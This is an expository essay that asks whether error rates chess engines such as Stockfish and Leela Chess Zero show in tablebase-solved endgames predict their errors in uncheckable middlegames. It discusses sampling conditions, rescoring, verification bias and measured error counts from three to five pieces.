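# Whether chess engine errors found in solved endgames predict errors in positions no one can check

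## What can be checked in chess and what counts as an engine error

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. Two of the leading engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, play far better than any human but still make mistakes. Anyone can count their mistakes in positions with seven or fewer pieces, because databases called endgame tablebases contain the correct result of every such position. Nobody knows the correct result of most positions with more pieces, and it is an open question whether the mistakes engines make in solved endgames predict their mistakes in those positions.

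Engines certainly make errors on the full board. Under perfect play, every game from the starting position would have the same result, but when a strong engine plays against itself, White wins some games and Black wins others. Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, take this as evidence that the engine errs, though the results alone don't show on which move. Martin Müller, who presented that work in a talk, ended by asking whether it holds a lesson for medicine and safety-critical engineering, where people want strong guarantees of correctness.

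### Solving endgames backwards

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw if both sides play perfectly from there. This result is the position's game-theoretic value, which Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) call the minimax value in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, a study of human blunders. The rules determine the value of a finished game. Any other position has the same value as the most favorable position that the player to move can reach in one move.

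Tablebase builders work this out backwards from checkmate, because the possible continuations from a crowded position multiply too fast to trace forwards. The endgame of king and rook against king is small enough to follow by hand. In the table below, White has the rook, and a letter gives each square's column and a number gives its row.

| White king | White rook | Black king | To move | Label | Reason |
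|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b6 | h8 | b8 | Black | lost | checkmate |
| b6 | h7 | b8 | White | won in 1 half-move | rook to h8 gives the checkmate above |
| b6 | h7 | a8 | Black | lost in 2 | the only legal move, king to b8, gives the position above |
| c6 | h7 | a8 | White | won in 3 | king to b6 gives the position above |

A position with White to move gets the label "won" as soon as one move leads to a position already labelled lost for Black. A position with Black to move gets the label "lost" only when every legal move leads to a position already labelled won for White. The program repeats these two rules until a pass adds no new labels. Every position still unlabelled is a draw, such as one where Black can take an undefended rook and leave two bare kings, which can't mate each other.

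Captures turn an ending into one with fewer pieces, so builders of endgame tables solve three-piece endings first (counting the kings), then four-piece endings, and so on. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first complete seven-piece set in August 2018. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports that the set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes and took five months. Researchers have therefore solved every position with up to seven pieces, except that the tables ignore castling, which is rarely still possible so late in a game.

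A checkable position is one whose value someone can establish by tablebase, exact solver or proof. Tablebases can't cover the full board because it has too many positions. There are about 38 quadrillion positions with eight pieces, some ninety times as many as with seven, and people are still working on the eight-piece tablebases. A game starts with 32 pieces. A crowded position can still be checkable if, for example, a search proves a forced checkmate in three moves. Most middlegame positions are uncheckable for now.

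### Errors and misevaluations

An outcome-changing error is a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. In the last position in the table, king to b6 wins, with mate on the next move, and rook to h1 also wins, but more slowly. Rook to b7 is the only error of the three, because it leaves Black with no legal move while the king is not in check, which is stalemate, a draw. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) uses this definition in its tests of Leela and counts a slow win as correct play.

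In some positions, no move can be an error. A player who is already lost can't make the value any worse, as Anderson and colleagues point out, so researchers exclude lost positions before counting errors. Other positions are drawn whatever either side plays. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested both engines on 53,806 positions of king and knight against king and found no errors, but none were possible because neither side can force mate in that ending. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many such positions it includes.

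The definition also ignores how difficult a move makes the game for the opponent. If one drawing move sets the opponent a hard problem and another sets none, neither is an error. Anderson and colleagues mention a looser notion of blunder that would count the missed chance to set that problem, but they use the more clear-cut definition.

Many tablebases store a distance to mate, the number of half-moves to checkmate if the winner mates as fast as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. This distance affects what counts as an error only through the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. In the longest seven-piece ending, White needs 1,034 half-moves to force a winning capture. The position is listed as a win in tables that ignore the rule, but in a real game Black could claim a draw. The problem doesn't arise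 with three or four pieces, because every forced mate takes fewer than 100 half-moves.

Even in a solved endgame, an engine can fail to win a won position without making any move that a table listing only wins and draws would mark as wrong. Guid and Bratko found in 2012 that a leading program, at a low search depth and without tablebases, gave the same score, 4.92, to every won position of king and rook against king. Such a program has no basis for choosing a move that makes progress, so it can move the rook back and forth until the game is drawn under the fifty-move rule.

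That program judged correctly who was winning. The opposite fault, a misevaluation, is a wrong judgment of who stands better. An engine can make one and still choose the right move, because it chooses by comparing scores. If every score is too low by the same amount, the ranking of the moves doesn't change.

The usual example is a position that the physicist Roger Penrose composed, in which Black has a huge material advantage but the locked pawns leave the black pieces no way to use it. White, with a king and four pawns, can draw by moving the king back and forth. James Tagg of the Penrose Institute writes in ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* that the program Fritz got the result wrong after three quarters of a billion calculations. Datta writes in *CHESS#1244*, a newspaper column, that an engine defending White will still find the right moves and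 draw, even while its score shows White losing.

Datta gives no game record for this. *The Never Concept*, a set of tests on much older programs, offers partial support. Several programs picked the correct drawing move in a drawn position while scoring the position as lost, but this was one move, not a whole defence. The pattern doesn't hold for every engine. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) gave the original Penrose position to a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program. Its network gave every legal move the same probability, including moves that lose, and its search predicted a loss. The harm a misevaluation does depends on which moves are available. In a second position of the same type, White had two legal moves and both drew, so an error was impossible.

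An engine's score is therefore a poor substitute for a tablebase. An engine may rate one move above another even when both lead to the same result, and Anderson and colleagues warn that labeling errors by engine score would mix the player's mistakes with the engine's quirks.

### How the two engines choose a move

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero, trained on volunteers' computers. Its neural network takes a position and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value estimate, which is a number that estimates the game's result. The network learns both from games that the engine plays against itself. The engine's raw policy is the move with the highest probability before any search.

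In play, Leela adds Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each branching point the search follows the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average value estimate of the positions reached through that move so far. U is an exploration bonus:

U = C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and C is a factor that grows slowly. The engine visits moves with a high P early. As n rises, the bonus shrinks and the choice of which move to visit depends more on Q. When the search budget (the number of positions the engine may examine) runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

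Stockfish uses alpha-beta search. It examines moves, the replies to them, and so on, and abandons a line once it finds a reply that makes the line worse than an alternative it already has. This saves work without changing the result. Stockfish also skips or shortens lines that look unpromising, which saves much more work but can miss good moves. Since version 12, a small neural network has scored the positions at the ends of the lines. Sadmine and colleagues describe it as four layers deep and built for speed on an ordinary processor. Stockfish therefore examines far more positions than Leela but evaluates each one less thoroughly. The extra search doesn't always make up for this. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, report a game in which Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored itself seven pawns ahead against a fortress, a set-up that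 the stronger side cannot break.

Researchers have to test the raw network and the full engine separately because the network is much weaker on its own. Zahavy and colleagues put AlphaZero's policy alone about 1,000 points below the full program on the Elo scale of playing strength, a gap at which the stronger side should score more than 99% of the points. Even in an ending as simple as king and rook against king, an early, weak version of Leela's network made 69 errors in 24,692 positions without search, and none when it searched 400 positions per move.

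It would be convenient if search only ever removed errors, since the raw network's errors would then at least set an upper limit. Haque and colleagues looked at individual four-piece positions and found that it sometimes adds them:

- In one position a queen move to g1 wins and a queen move to a1 only draws. The policy slightly favoured the drawing move, 0.107 to 0.097. The value estimate after the winning move was much higher, 0.348 to 0.007, so the search switched to it after a few steps.
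- In another, a pawn move to d4 wins and a king move to b3 draws. The policy had this right, by 0.356 to 0.348. The value estimate had it backwards, and with budgets of up to 1,600 positions the full engine played the drawing move. It needed about 2,700 to settle on the win.

The raw policy's errors come from its move probabilities, while many of the searching engine's errors come from the value estimate, so we may learn little about one by testing the other. Monroe and Chalmers compare players that take the policy's top move with players that evaluate the position after each legal move and pick the best. AlphaZero's network is rated 1620 with the first method and 1853 with the second. Stockfish's network returns a score but no move probabilities, so a "raw policy" for Stockfish presumably means something close to the second method.

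### Rate, ranking, kind and location

A count of an engine's errors in all the small endings might predict four things about its errors in positions nobody can check.

- Rate is how frequent the errors are: an engine that spoils 1% of won rook endings might also spoil 1% of won middlegames.
- Ranking is which engine makes more of them: if Leela errs less than Stockfish with four pieces, it might err less with twenty.
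- Kind is what type they are: an engine that overrates extra material behind locked pawns in a small ending might do the same on a crowded board.
- Location is in which positions they lie: if errors pile up where a pawn is about to promote, an analyst might know which middlegame moves to double-check.

A method can predict two engines' approximate error rates correctly but be wrong about which engine errs less. The raw-network results of Sadmine and colleagues include an example. In won positions with a king and a pawn on each side, Stockfish's network erred 1.60% of the time and Leela's 1.82%. With a king and a queen on each side, Stockfish's network erred 1.93% of the time and Leela's 1.57%. Someone who used the first ending to predict that both rates in the second would fall between 1.5% and 2%, with Stockfish's again lower, would have been right about the range but wrong about the order.

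Two engines can also keep the same ranking when their error rates change. Leela's raw network was ahead on four sets of four-piece positions. When Sadmine and colleagues let both engines search 400 positions, both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela was still ahead.

The ranking of engines carries over from one ending to another more reliably than the kinds of position in which they err. In won positions with a queen against a pawn, Stockfish's raw network erred less than Leela's, and it still did so when White also had a rook. But in the first ending, White was attacking the pawn in 35% of the positions where Stockfish erred and 41% of those it played correctly. With the extra rook, the figures were 87% and 58%. In the first ending, then, errors were slightly less common when White was attacking the pawn, while in the second they were much more common. A middlegame differs from either ending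 far more than the two endings differ from each other. Such a difference between the positions tested and the positions of interest is called distribution shift.

Identifying a kind of error does not show how often an engine makes it. AlphaZero solved 3.64% of a set of 53 fortress and Penrose-type puzzles that Zahavy and colleagues assembled. This is good evidence of a blind spot, a recognisable class of positions in which an engine errs systematically. But chess players composed and collected those puzzles to fool computers, and this selection effect means the result is not evidence of how often the engine errs in its games.

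## When an error rate measured on checkable positions applies to others

An engine's error rate over a set of positions depends on what the set contains. Suppose someone sorts the positions into types that don't overlap, such as open positions and positions with blocked pawns. The overall rate is then each type's share of the set times the engine's error rate on that type, added up:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

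Here w is the share of positions that belong to a type, and e is the fraction of those positions in which the engine makes an error that changes the outcome. The formula follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any set of positions and any way of sorting them into types.

To predict the error rate in middlegames, an analyst can take the shares from middlegames and the error rates from solved endgames. The shares are easy to get, because a program can recognise a blocked position without knowing who is winning. The error rates are the hard part. The prediction is correct if three conditions hold:

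- Fair sampling: the positions checked are a fair sample of the checkable positions of their type.
- Equal rates: within each type, the engine errs as often in middlegames as in endgames.
- Coverage: every type that occurs in middlegames also occurs among the checked endgames.

These conditions come from subtracting the prediction from the truth. For one type, let m be the measured error rate, c the real rate over all checkable positions of that type, and u the real rate over the uncheckable ones. The type adds w × m to the prediction and w × u to the true rate, so the gap is

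w(u − m) = w(u − c) + w(c − m)

Fair sampling makes c − m zero, apart from chance variation, and equal rates make u − c zero. The analyst also needs coverage, because a type that never occurs in the checked set has no m. The gaps could cancel by chance when these conditions fail, but nobody could know that without checking the middlegames.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. An engine errs in 0.1% of open positions and 5% of blocked ones. Blocked positions make up 2% of the endgames and 20% of the middlegames.

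| Set of positions | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Endgames | 98% × 0.1% + 2% × 5% | 0.198% |
| Middlegames, same rates for each type | 80% × 0.1% + 20% × 5% | 1.08% |
| Middlegames, blocked ones err at 15% | 80% × 0.1% + 20% × 15% | 3.08% |
| Same, but 10% are attacks on a castled king | 70% × 0.1% + 20% × 15% + 10% × unknown | 3.07% to 13.07% |

Applying the endgame rate directly would predict an error rate of 0.198% for the middlegames. Correcting for their larger share of blocked positions raises the prediction to 1.08%, and endgame data can't support any further correction. If blocked middlegames are harder than blocked endgames, the real rate could be 3.08%, and the endgame data would be the same.

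The last row adds a type of position with no endgame counterpart. An attack on a castled king usually involves several attacking pieces, several defenders and a row of pawns in front of the king, and seven pieces are too few for that. The endgame results don't limit how high or low the error rate in such attacks could be, so the analyst can only give a range, from the rate if the engine never errs in them to the rate if it always does.

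The mix of positions can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second engine errs in 0.3% of open positions and 1% of blocked ones, in both endgames and middlegames. It errs more often than the first engine in the endgames (0.314% against 0.198%) but less often in the middlegames of the table's second row (0.44% against 1.08%). Comparing the raw endgame totals would therefore give the wrong order for the middlegames, but correcting for the mix would give the right one, because all three conditions hold here. If one engine errs less than the other on every type of position, no change of mix can reverse the order.

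### Choosing the types

Whether the conditions hold depends on how the analyst sorts positions into types. If the types are very broad, coverage is easy because every type includes some checkable positions, but equal error rates within a type become implausible. "Blocked positions", for example, would include both a five-piece ending and a board with sixteen pawns. Very narrow types make equal rates plausible, but coverage fails because some uncheckable positions have no checkable position of the same type. If every position is its own type, no middlegame has a match.

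Error rates may depend on something other than the number of pieces, though piece count is an obvious way to sort positions and researchers can measure how error rates change from three pieces to five. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, a discussion among Leela users, one user reported that a Leela network did worse after five or six exchanges of pieces than in the opening or the endgame. The proposed explanation was that lines open up at that stage while the queens often remain on the board. The experiment was informal and used Stockfish as the standard, so I wouldn't put much weight on the result.

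 If the explanation is right, though, endings with queens would be a better guide to such middlegames than endings without them.

### Which positions people can check

The shares also depend on which positions someone wants to know about. For example, Marc Bourzutschky built tables for some eight-piece positions, and in 2025 Niklas Fiekas began working with him to bring them online. According to Lichess' *Op1*, the tables cover positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture.

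Bourzutschky chose this subset because it takes much less computation to solve. Before solving an ending, a tablebase builder normally has to solve every ending that a promotion could lead to. Two opposed pawns can't promote without a capture, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position already in the tables. There are also only 120 ways to place such a pair, compared with 2,256 for two pawns in general.

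The new tables contain 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach, because the starting position has eight pairs of opposed pawns and at least one pair often survives. Suppose an engine errs in 1% of positions with opposed pawns and 0.2% of those without (invented numbers again). Its error rate is then about 0.21% over all legal eight-piece positions and 0.6% over those from games. A test on every legal position of an ending can therefore give a very different result from a test on positions that players reached.

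The new tables don't cover the other half of the eight-piece endings from games, where no pawns are opposed and a race to promote is more likely. But they allow a small test of the equal-rates condition. A researcher could measure an engine's error rates on seven-piece positions with opposed pawns, use them to predict its rates on eight-piece positions with opposed pawns, and check the predictions against the new tables.

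### Leela's developers correct its endgame training data

Developers can use tablebases to fix an engine's endgame errors as well as to find them. If they do, its endgame error rate falls and may no longer indicate how often it errs in other positions.

Leela's developers do this. killrducky (2018), in *TB Rescoring*, described the procedure when the project first tried it, in a training run called test30:

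1. Volunteers' computers play games without tablebases and send them to the project's server.
2. The server finds the first position with five or fewer pieces that follows a capture or a pawn move and in which neither side can castle.
3. It looks up that position and gives the tablebase result to every position up to that point in the game.
4. It finds the next such position and does the same for the moves in between.

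Suppose White wins a game after Black misplays a drawn five-piece ending. This rescoring trains the network to evaluate all the positions before the ending as draws instead of wins for White.

Leela Chess Zero kept the method. *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes the project's rescorer as a tool for processing training data, mainly for setting correct results from endgame databases and passing them back to earlier moves. The release notes for *lc0 v0.32.0* still list work on the rescorer's code.

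Rescoring improves the middlegame data too, but less. If Black misplays a drawn middlegame and reaches a lost five-piece ending, the tablebase confirms the loss, and the network learns to treat the drawn middlegame as lost too. Rescoring also can't correct games that end with more than five pieces on the board. Leela's value estimate is therefore probably more accurate in small endgames than in middlegames, for reasons unrelated to how hard the positions are. killrducky gives no error rates from before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unclear.

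Training an engine on correct results doesn't fix every problem, even in endgames. In *Leela endgame training?*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, one user complained that Leela took as long as possible to win a simple queen ending, and another blamed rescoring. That is only a forum user's explanation, but it is plausible because a label of "won" doesn't distinguish a quick win from a slow one.

### Stockfish learns from Leela

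Stockfish's developers first adopted a network trained on Leela's data in June 2021, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021). For Stockfish 14, they combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. By Stockfish 18, the training process could use over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored all of them with a strong Leela network.

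Here, "rescored" means that the Stockfish developers replaced each position's score with a Leela network's estimate. Leela's own rescorer instead looks up exact results in a tablebase. Those results can still affect Stockfish indirectly, because Leela's network has learned from them.

If Leela's network misjudges some kind of middlegame, Stockfish's network trains on the misjudgment. The two engines search differently, so one may still find the right move where the other doesn't. But their agreement about a middlegame is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if they had learned separately.

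### Fishtest and rare errors

Most changes to Stockfish, including new networks, have to pass fishtest, a system in which volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one. Under the rules in Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change first has to pass a test with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, and then another with six times as much time. A patch that adds a lot of complexity has to show a big benefit.

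The number of games depends on the results, because the system uses a sequential test, described in Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*. The test compares how well two hypotheses about the difference in strength explain the results so far, and stops when the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Changes that only remove code are tested with an easier pair of hypotheses, because the aim is only to show that the engine hasn't become weaker.

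One such simplification, from December 2025, appears in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1353* (2025). It passed after 92,096 games at the short time limit and 50,064 at the long one. In the short games, the new version won 23,888 and lost 23,728.

Those figures suggest how hard it is for a fix to a rare error to pass testing. Suppose a patch fixes a blind spot and so turns one loss into a draw in every 10,000 games, a gain of about 0.035 Elo points. With results as spread out as in the December test, it would take roughly 100 million games for that gain to reach two standard errors, so a working fix could easily fail. The opponent in these tests has the same blind spot, so it is unlikely to steer towards positions that exploit it.

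Fishtest therefore lowers error rates mainly in positions that often decide games between two nearly identical engines, including common endgames and middlegames. An engine can still err often in rare endgames and middlegames, so a tablebase test full of strange endings could overstate how often it errs in normal play.

Developers sometimes repair a well-known weakness. According to the Stockfish 18 announcement, a refined search detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses significantly better than before. The search adjusts its evaluations using patterns it finds as it goes, a general improvement rather than a special rule for fortresses. The announcement doesn't give a failure rate for fortresses before or after the change.

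### Collections of engine failures

Published collections have the opposite bias, because people choose positions that engines get wrong. In *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*, Copeland gathered examples under ten headings, including closed positions, fortresses, trapped pieces and long-term planning. Many came from two test sets popular on TalkChess. Copeland included a position if a strong human could grasp the key idea quickly but an engine had to search to a great depth.

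Like the puzzles given to AlphaZero, such a collection can show what kinds of error an engine makes but not how often it makes them. In the worked example, 10,000 middlegames with a 5% error rate in blocked positions would contain 8 errors in open positions and 100 in blocked ones. The engine plays 95% of the blocked positions correctly, but they would make up 93% of a complete collection of its errors, so a reader might conclude that it is hopeless at them.

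Copeland's rule also leaves out any error that a strong human can't recognise. Such errors may be a large part of what a superhuman engine gets wrong, so even the list of kinds of error is incomplete. Collections also go out of date. Copeland wrote when Stockfish 13 was current, and noted that engines of that time immediately solved two famous positions that earlier engines had failed to solve, one from Kasparov's 1997 match with Deep Blue and one from Kramnik's match with Leko.

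### Verification bias and selective labels

Checking an unrepresentative part of the cases leads to what medical statisticians call verification bias. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and a test detects 800 of them. Doctors then order a biopsy for 90% of the patients who test positive and 10% of those who test negative. The biopsies confirm the disease in 720 patients who tested positive and 20 who tested negative. Based on the confirmed cases alone, the test appears to detect 97% of patients with the disease, when it actually detects 80%.

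An analyst who examines a chess position only when Leela and Stockfish disagree makes the same mistake, because the analyst will miss errors that both engines share. The engines' shared training data makes such errors more likely.

The medical figures can be corrected by dividing each count by the chance of a biopsy. Dividing 720 by 0.9 gives 800, and dividing 20 by 0.1 gives 200, which restores the true rate of 80%. This works if the chance of a biopsy depended only on the test result and every kind of patient had some chance of one. The second requirement is the coverage condition, and most middlegames fail it. They have no chance of a tablebase check, so the correction would mean dividing by zero.

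A related problem, selective labels, arises when a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A court can see whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether a jailed one would have done so. In chess, the players' moves determine whether a game ever reaches a tablebase. A game that ends in a successful attack on the king usually doesn't. The middlegames that Leela's server can relabel are therefore likely to include too many quiet ones, where the players traded pieces and reached an endgame.

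### Estimating errors without any answers

Machine learning researchers often want to know how accurate a model is on new data that nobody has labelled. If the new data differ from the labelled data, researchers can't estimate that accuracy without making assumptions. Imagine two worlds with the same labelled data, the same model and the same new questions, where the model's answers to those questions are right in one world and wrong in the other. Any estimation method receives the same information in both worlds and gives the same estimate, so it must be wrong in at least one.

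Chess differs in that every position has a fixed value, so only one of the two worlds is logically possible, but for most middlegames nobody can work out which. The rules help a little because they require the values of related positions to be consistent, so an engine that gives inconsistent values must be wrong about at least one position.

A common shortcut is to use the model's own confidence. An analyst could check how often Leela is right in endgames where it estimates a 90% chance of winning, then assume that the same estimate is equally reliable in middlegames. This replaces the equal-rates condition with a similar assumption about confidence. Rescoring is a reason to doubt that assumption, because it means Leela's value estimate trains on more accurate results in endgames than in middlegames.

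### The human blunder study

The closest precedent for using endgames as a sample of decisions is research on people. Anderson and colleagues took about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between strong players. They extracted every position with six or fewer pieces and checked the move played against a tablebase. After removing lost positions, they had 24.6 million decisions by the amateurs and 880,000 by the tournament players, whom they call grandmasters.

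They wanted to know what best predicts a blunder: the player's skill, the time left on the clock, or the difficulty of the position. Their simplest measure of difficulty is the blunder potential, β, which is the number of legal moves that would be blunders divided by the number of all legal moves. A player who moved at random would blunder with probability β. Real players do much better, and a simple model fits their results quite well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, so that

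blunder rate = β / (c(1 − β) + β)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the grandmasters. The model gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Grandmasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The difficulty of a position affected how often players blundered more than their skill did. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often than amateurs rated 1800 whose positions had a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

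Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict blunders in a set of 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was 75% accurate using difficulty features, 73% using blunder potential alone, 55% using skill and 53% using time. Adding skill and time to the difficulty features didn't improve accuracy. Skill still mattered when the position was held fixed, with the player's rating alone giving 62% accuracy on average across 25 positions that each had more than 500 blunders.

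The most useful lesson for engines is that error rates are hard to compare unless the positions are equally difficult. In several common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. These were won positions in which the player risked nothing worse than a draw, so deliberate gambling can't explain the extra blunders. A stronger engine could likewise make more errors than a weaker one in particular positions.

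Anderson and colleagues used small endgames as a model system for studying decisions and didn't test their predictions on larger positions. Their study therefore doesn't show that endgame errors predict middlegame errors, even for humans.

Their model of blunders also transfers poorly to engines. It treats a blunder as a random slip that becomes more likely as the number of bad moves grows. For an engine with c = 10,000, an invented value, in a position where only one of 30 moves is sound, the model predicts an error about 0.3% of the time. AlphaZero failed on more than 96% of the fortress and Penrose-type puzzles described earlier. Random slips wouldn't make a new program keep failing on puzzles that older programs also failed. The type of position matters in a way that a count of bad moves doesn't capture.

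A more basic limitation of blunder potential is that nobody can calculate it for an uncheckable middlegame, because the calculation requires the value of the position after every legal move. Engine scores are a poor substitute for those values.

People can judge difficulty to some extent without a tablebase. Anderson and colleagues showed 720 volunteers pairs of positions and asked which one White had blundered in. The volunteers were right 69% of the time, while the program with tablebase information was right 79% of the time. But the volunteers were judging where other humans go wrong, and an engine may go wrong in different places.

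## Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish on three, four and five pieces

The smallest test of the question is to use an engine's errors in four-piece endings to predict its errors in five-piece endings. Tablebases cover both, so anyone can check the prediction. Martin Müller's group at the University of Alberta has published error counts for Leela and Stockfish that are detailed enough for this test, although the group's aim was to see how far the engines are from perfect play.

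### How the group counted errors

Haque and colleagues gave Leela positions from nine endings, three with three pieces and six with four, and recorded the move it chose in each position. They left out endings that are nearly always drawn and four-piece endings that only one side can win. They also excluded positions where every legal move leads to the same result, because no move there can be a mistake. This left about 54,000 three-piece positions and 20.6 million four-piece positions.

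They tested two networks from the same training run. The strong one was rated 3062, based on games against other Leela networks. The weak one was rated 1717 and had received only 60 updates since it started from random play. Each network chose moves without search and with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, where a simulation is one step of growing the search tree. Leela uses 800 simulations per move in its training games.

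Haque's thesis (2021) adds one five-piece ending: king, queen and rook against king and queen. Looking up all its positions would have taken about 82 days of computing, so Haque sampled 1% of them at random. Removing illegal positions and those where no mistake was possible left 830,716.

### Error rates from three to five pieces

These are the strong network's average error rates. The last column uses the error counts, which are more precise than the rounded rates.

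| Simulations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces | Growth from four to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% | 8 times |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.0857% | 25 times |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.0516% | 43 times |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.0278% | 64 times |

If the raw policy's error rate kept growing eightfold with each added piece, it would be 15% with six pieces and 120% with seven. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the growth has to slow down at some point, but these figures don't show where.

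The analyst could instead extrapolate the odds of an error (errors divided by correct moves), because odds can grow without limit. That gives error rates of 13% for six pieces, 56% for seven and 91% for eight. These rates are possible, but a player who picked moves at random would probably err less than 91% of the time.

The extrapolation is even odder for the searching engine. Its predicted error rate at seven pieces is 53% with 400 simulations and 115% with 1,600, so quadrupling the search would more than double the errors. But in every ending the group tested, the same change reduced the number of errors or left it at zero.

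Results from whole games also make such high error rates implausible. According to Stockfish's FAQ, top engines draw nearly all their games against engines of similar strength when they start from a balanced opening. If both engines regularly turned drawn positions into lost ones, the opponent would have to make an offsetting error nearly every time to produce that record. These engines search far more than 1,600 simulations, so their results don't rule out a high error rate for the raw policy.

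### Why the growth factor is unreliable

The main problem with the 1% sample is that it all comes from one ending. Haque chose that ending partly because it includes very long wins, which guarantee some positions that are difficult for humans. The sample's size is less of a concern, because it contains about 15,400 raw-policy errors, enough to estimate the error rate for that ending to within about 0.03 percentage points.

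Error rates differ widely between endings with the same number of pieces. With four pieces on the board, the raw policy erred in 0.010% of positions with a rook on each side and 0.44% of positions with a pawn on each side, more than 40 times as often. The measured increase from four pieces to five would have been about fourfold if Haque had tested only the pawn ending at four pieces, and about 180-fold if Haque had tested only the rook ending.

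The three-piece average has a similar weakness because it rests on five errors, all in king and pawn against king. The amount of training also affects how much the error rate grows when a piece is added. From three to four pieces, the rate grew 25-fold for the strong network and less than tenfold for the weak one.

A fairer comparison is between the five-piece ending and the four-piece endings it turns into when White loses a piece. Without the rook, it becomes queen against queen. Without White's queen, it becomes rook against queen, which the group tested with the colours swapped. The raw policy's error rates, separated by the correct result, are:

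| Four-piece ending | Correct result | With four pieces | With five pieces | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | Win | 0.296% | 1.137% | 4 times |
| Queen against queen | Draw | 0.027% | 5.186% | 189 times |
| Queen against rook | Win | 0.153% | 1.137% | 7 times |
| Queen against rook | Draw | 2.01% | 5.186% | 2.6 times |

The error rate rises in all four comparisons, so an analyst could have correctly predicted that an extra piece would mean more errors. The size of the increase is harder to predict. Even when an analyst sorts positions by material and result, which is about as fine a sorting as they could hope for, the equal-rates condition fails, in one comparison by a factor of nearly 200.

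Sadmine and colleagues' data give a second estimate, from tests of both engines on seven four-piece endings and on 1% samples of six five-piece endings. When their counts are added up, Leela's raw error rate rises from 0.88% with four pieces to 1.70% with five, a factor of about 1.9, and Stockfish's rises from 1.48% to 1.63%, a factor of about 1.1. If each additional piece multiplied the rates by the same factors, Leela's would pass 100% at twelve pieces, while Stockfish's would still be about 25% with all 32 pieces on the board. These forecasts disagree with each other and with the one from Haque's data, even though all three start from the same kind of measurement, which is a good reason to trust none of them.

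### The ranking of the engines

Sadmine and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 and version 0.29 of Leela. They separated won positions from drawn ones, which gives two sets of positions for most endings. Without search, the engine with fewer errors changed twice as the number of pieces rose:

- With three pieces, Stockfish made 19 errors and Leela 196, all in won positions.
- With four pieces, Leela had the lower error rate in 11 of 14 sets.
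- With five pieces, Stockfish had the lower error rate in 9 of 12 sets.

The engines' ranking on three-piece endings was wrong for most four-piece sets, and their ranking on four-piece endings was wrong for most five-piece sets.

The totals are less clear-cut than the number of sets each engine won:

| Positions | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Four pieces, won | 1.57% | 0.93% |
| Five pieces, won | 1.40% | 1.66% |
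| Four pieces, drawn | 1.36% | 0.81% |
| Five pieces, drawn | 2.61% | 1.86% |
| Four pieces, all | 1.48% | 0.88% |
| Five pieces, all | 1.63% | 1.70% |

In won positions the ranking reverses. In drawn positions Leela stays ahead overall, although Stockfish did better in four of the six five-piece endings. Leela's lead comes from one ending, bishop and knight against pawn, which accounts for three quarters of Stockfish's errors in drawn five-piece positions. Without it, Stockfish would be ahead, with an error rate of 0.89% against Leela's 1.26%. Over all five-piece positions the two engines are almost level, so which one ranks higher depends on how many positions of each ending the test includes.

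The engines' ranking usually did not hold even between similar endings. Removing a white piece from a five-piece ending sometimes leaves a four-piece ending that Sadmine and colleagues also tested. For example, queen and bishop against pawn becomes queen against pawn. There are six such pairs, and separating won from drawn positions gives twelve comparisons. The engine that erred less with four pieces also erred less with five in only four of the twelve. One of those four is the won positions of queen against pawn, where Stockfish still erred less after White gained a rook.

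Always predicting a reversal would have been right eight times. I wouldn't make that a rule, because the comparisons share endings and in every five-piece ending White has two pieces against a lone pawn. The four-piece sets are more varied, and most have no pawns.

Stockfish's design may explain part of the change. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a version of its network with eight output parts, chosen by the number of pieces on the board. One part scores positions with up to four pieces, the next scores those with five to eight, and so on. If the network in Stockfish 15.1 worked this way, different parts scored four-piece and five-piece positions, so one extra piece would be a large change for the engine. Sadmine and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

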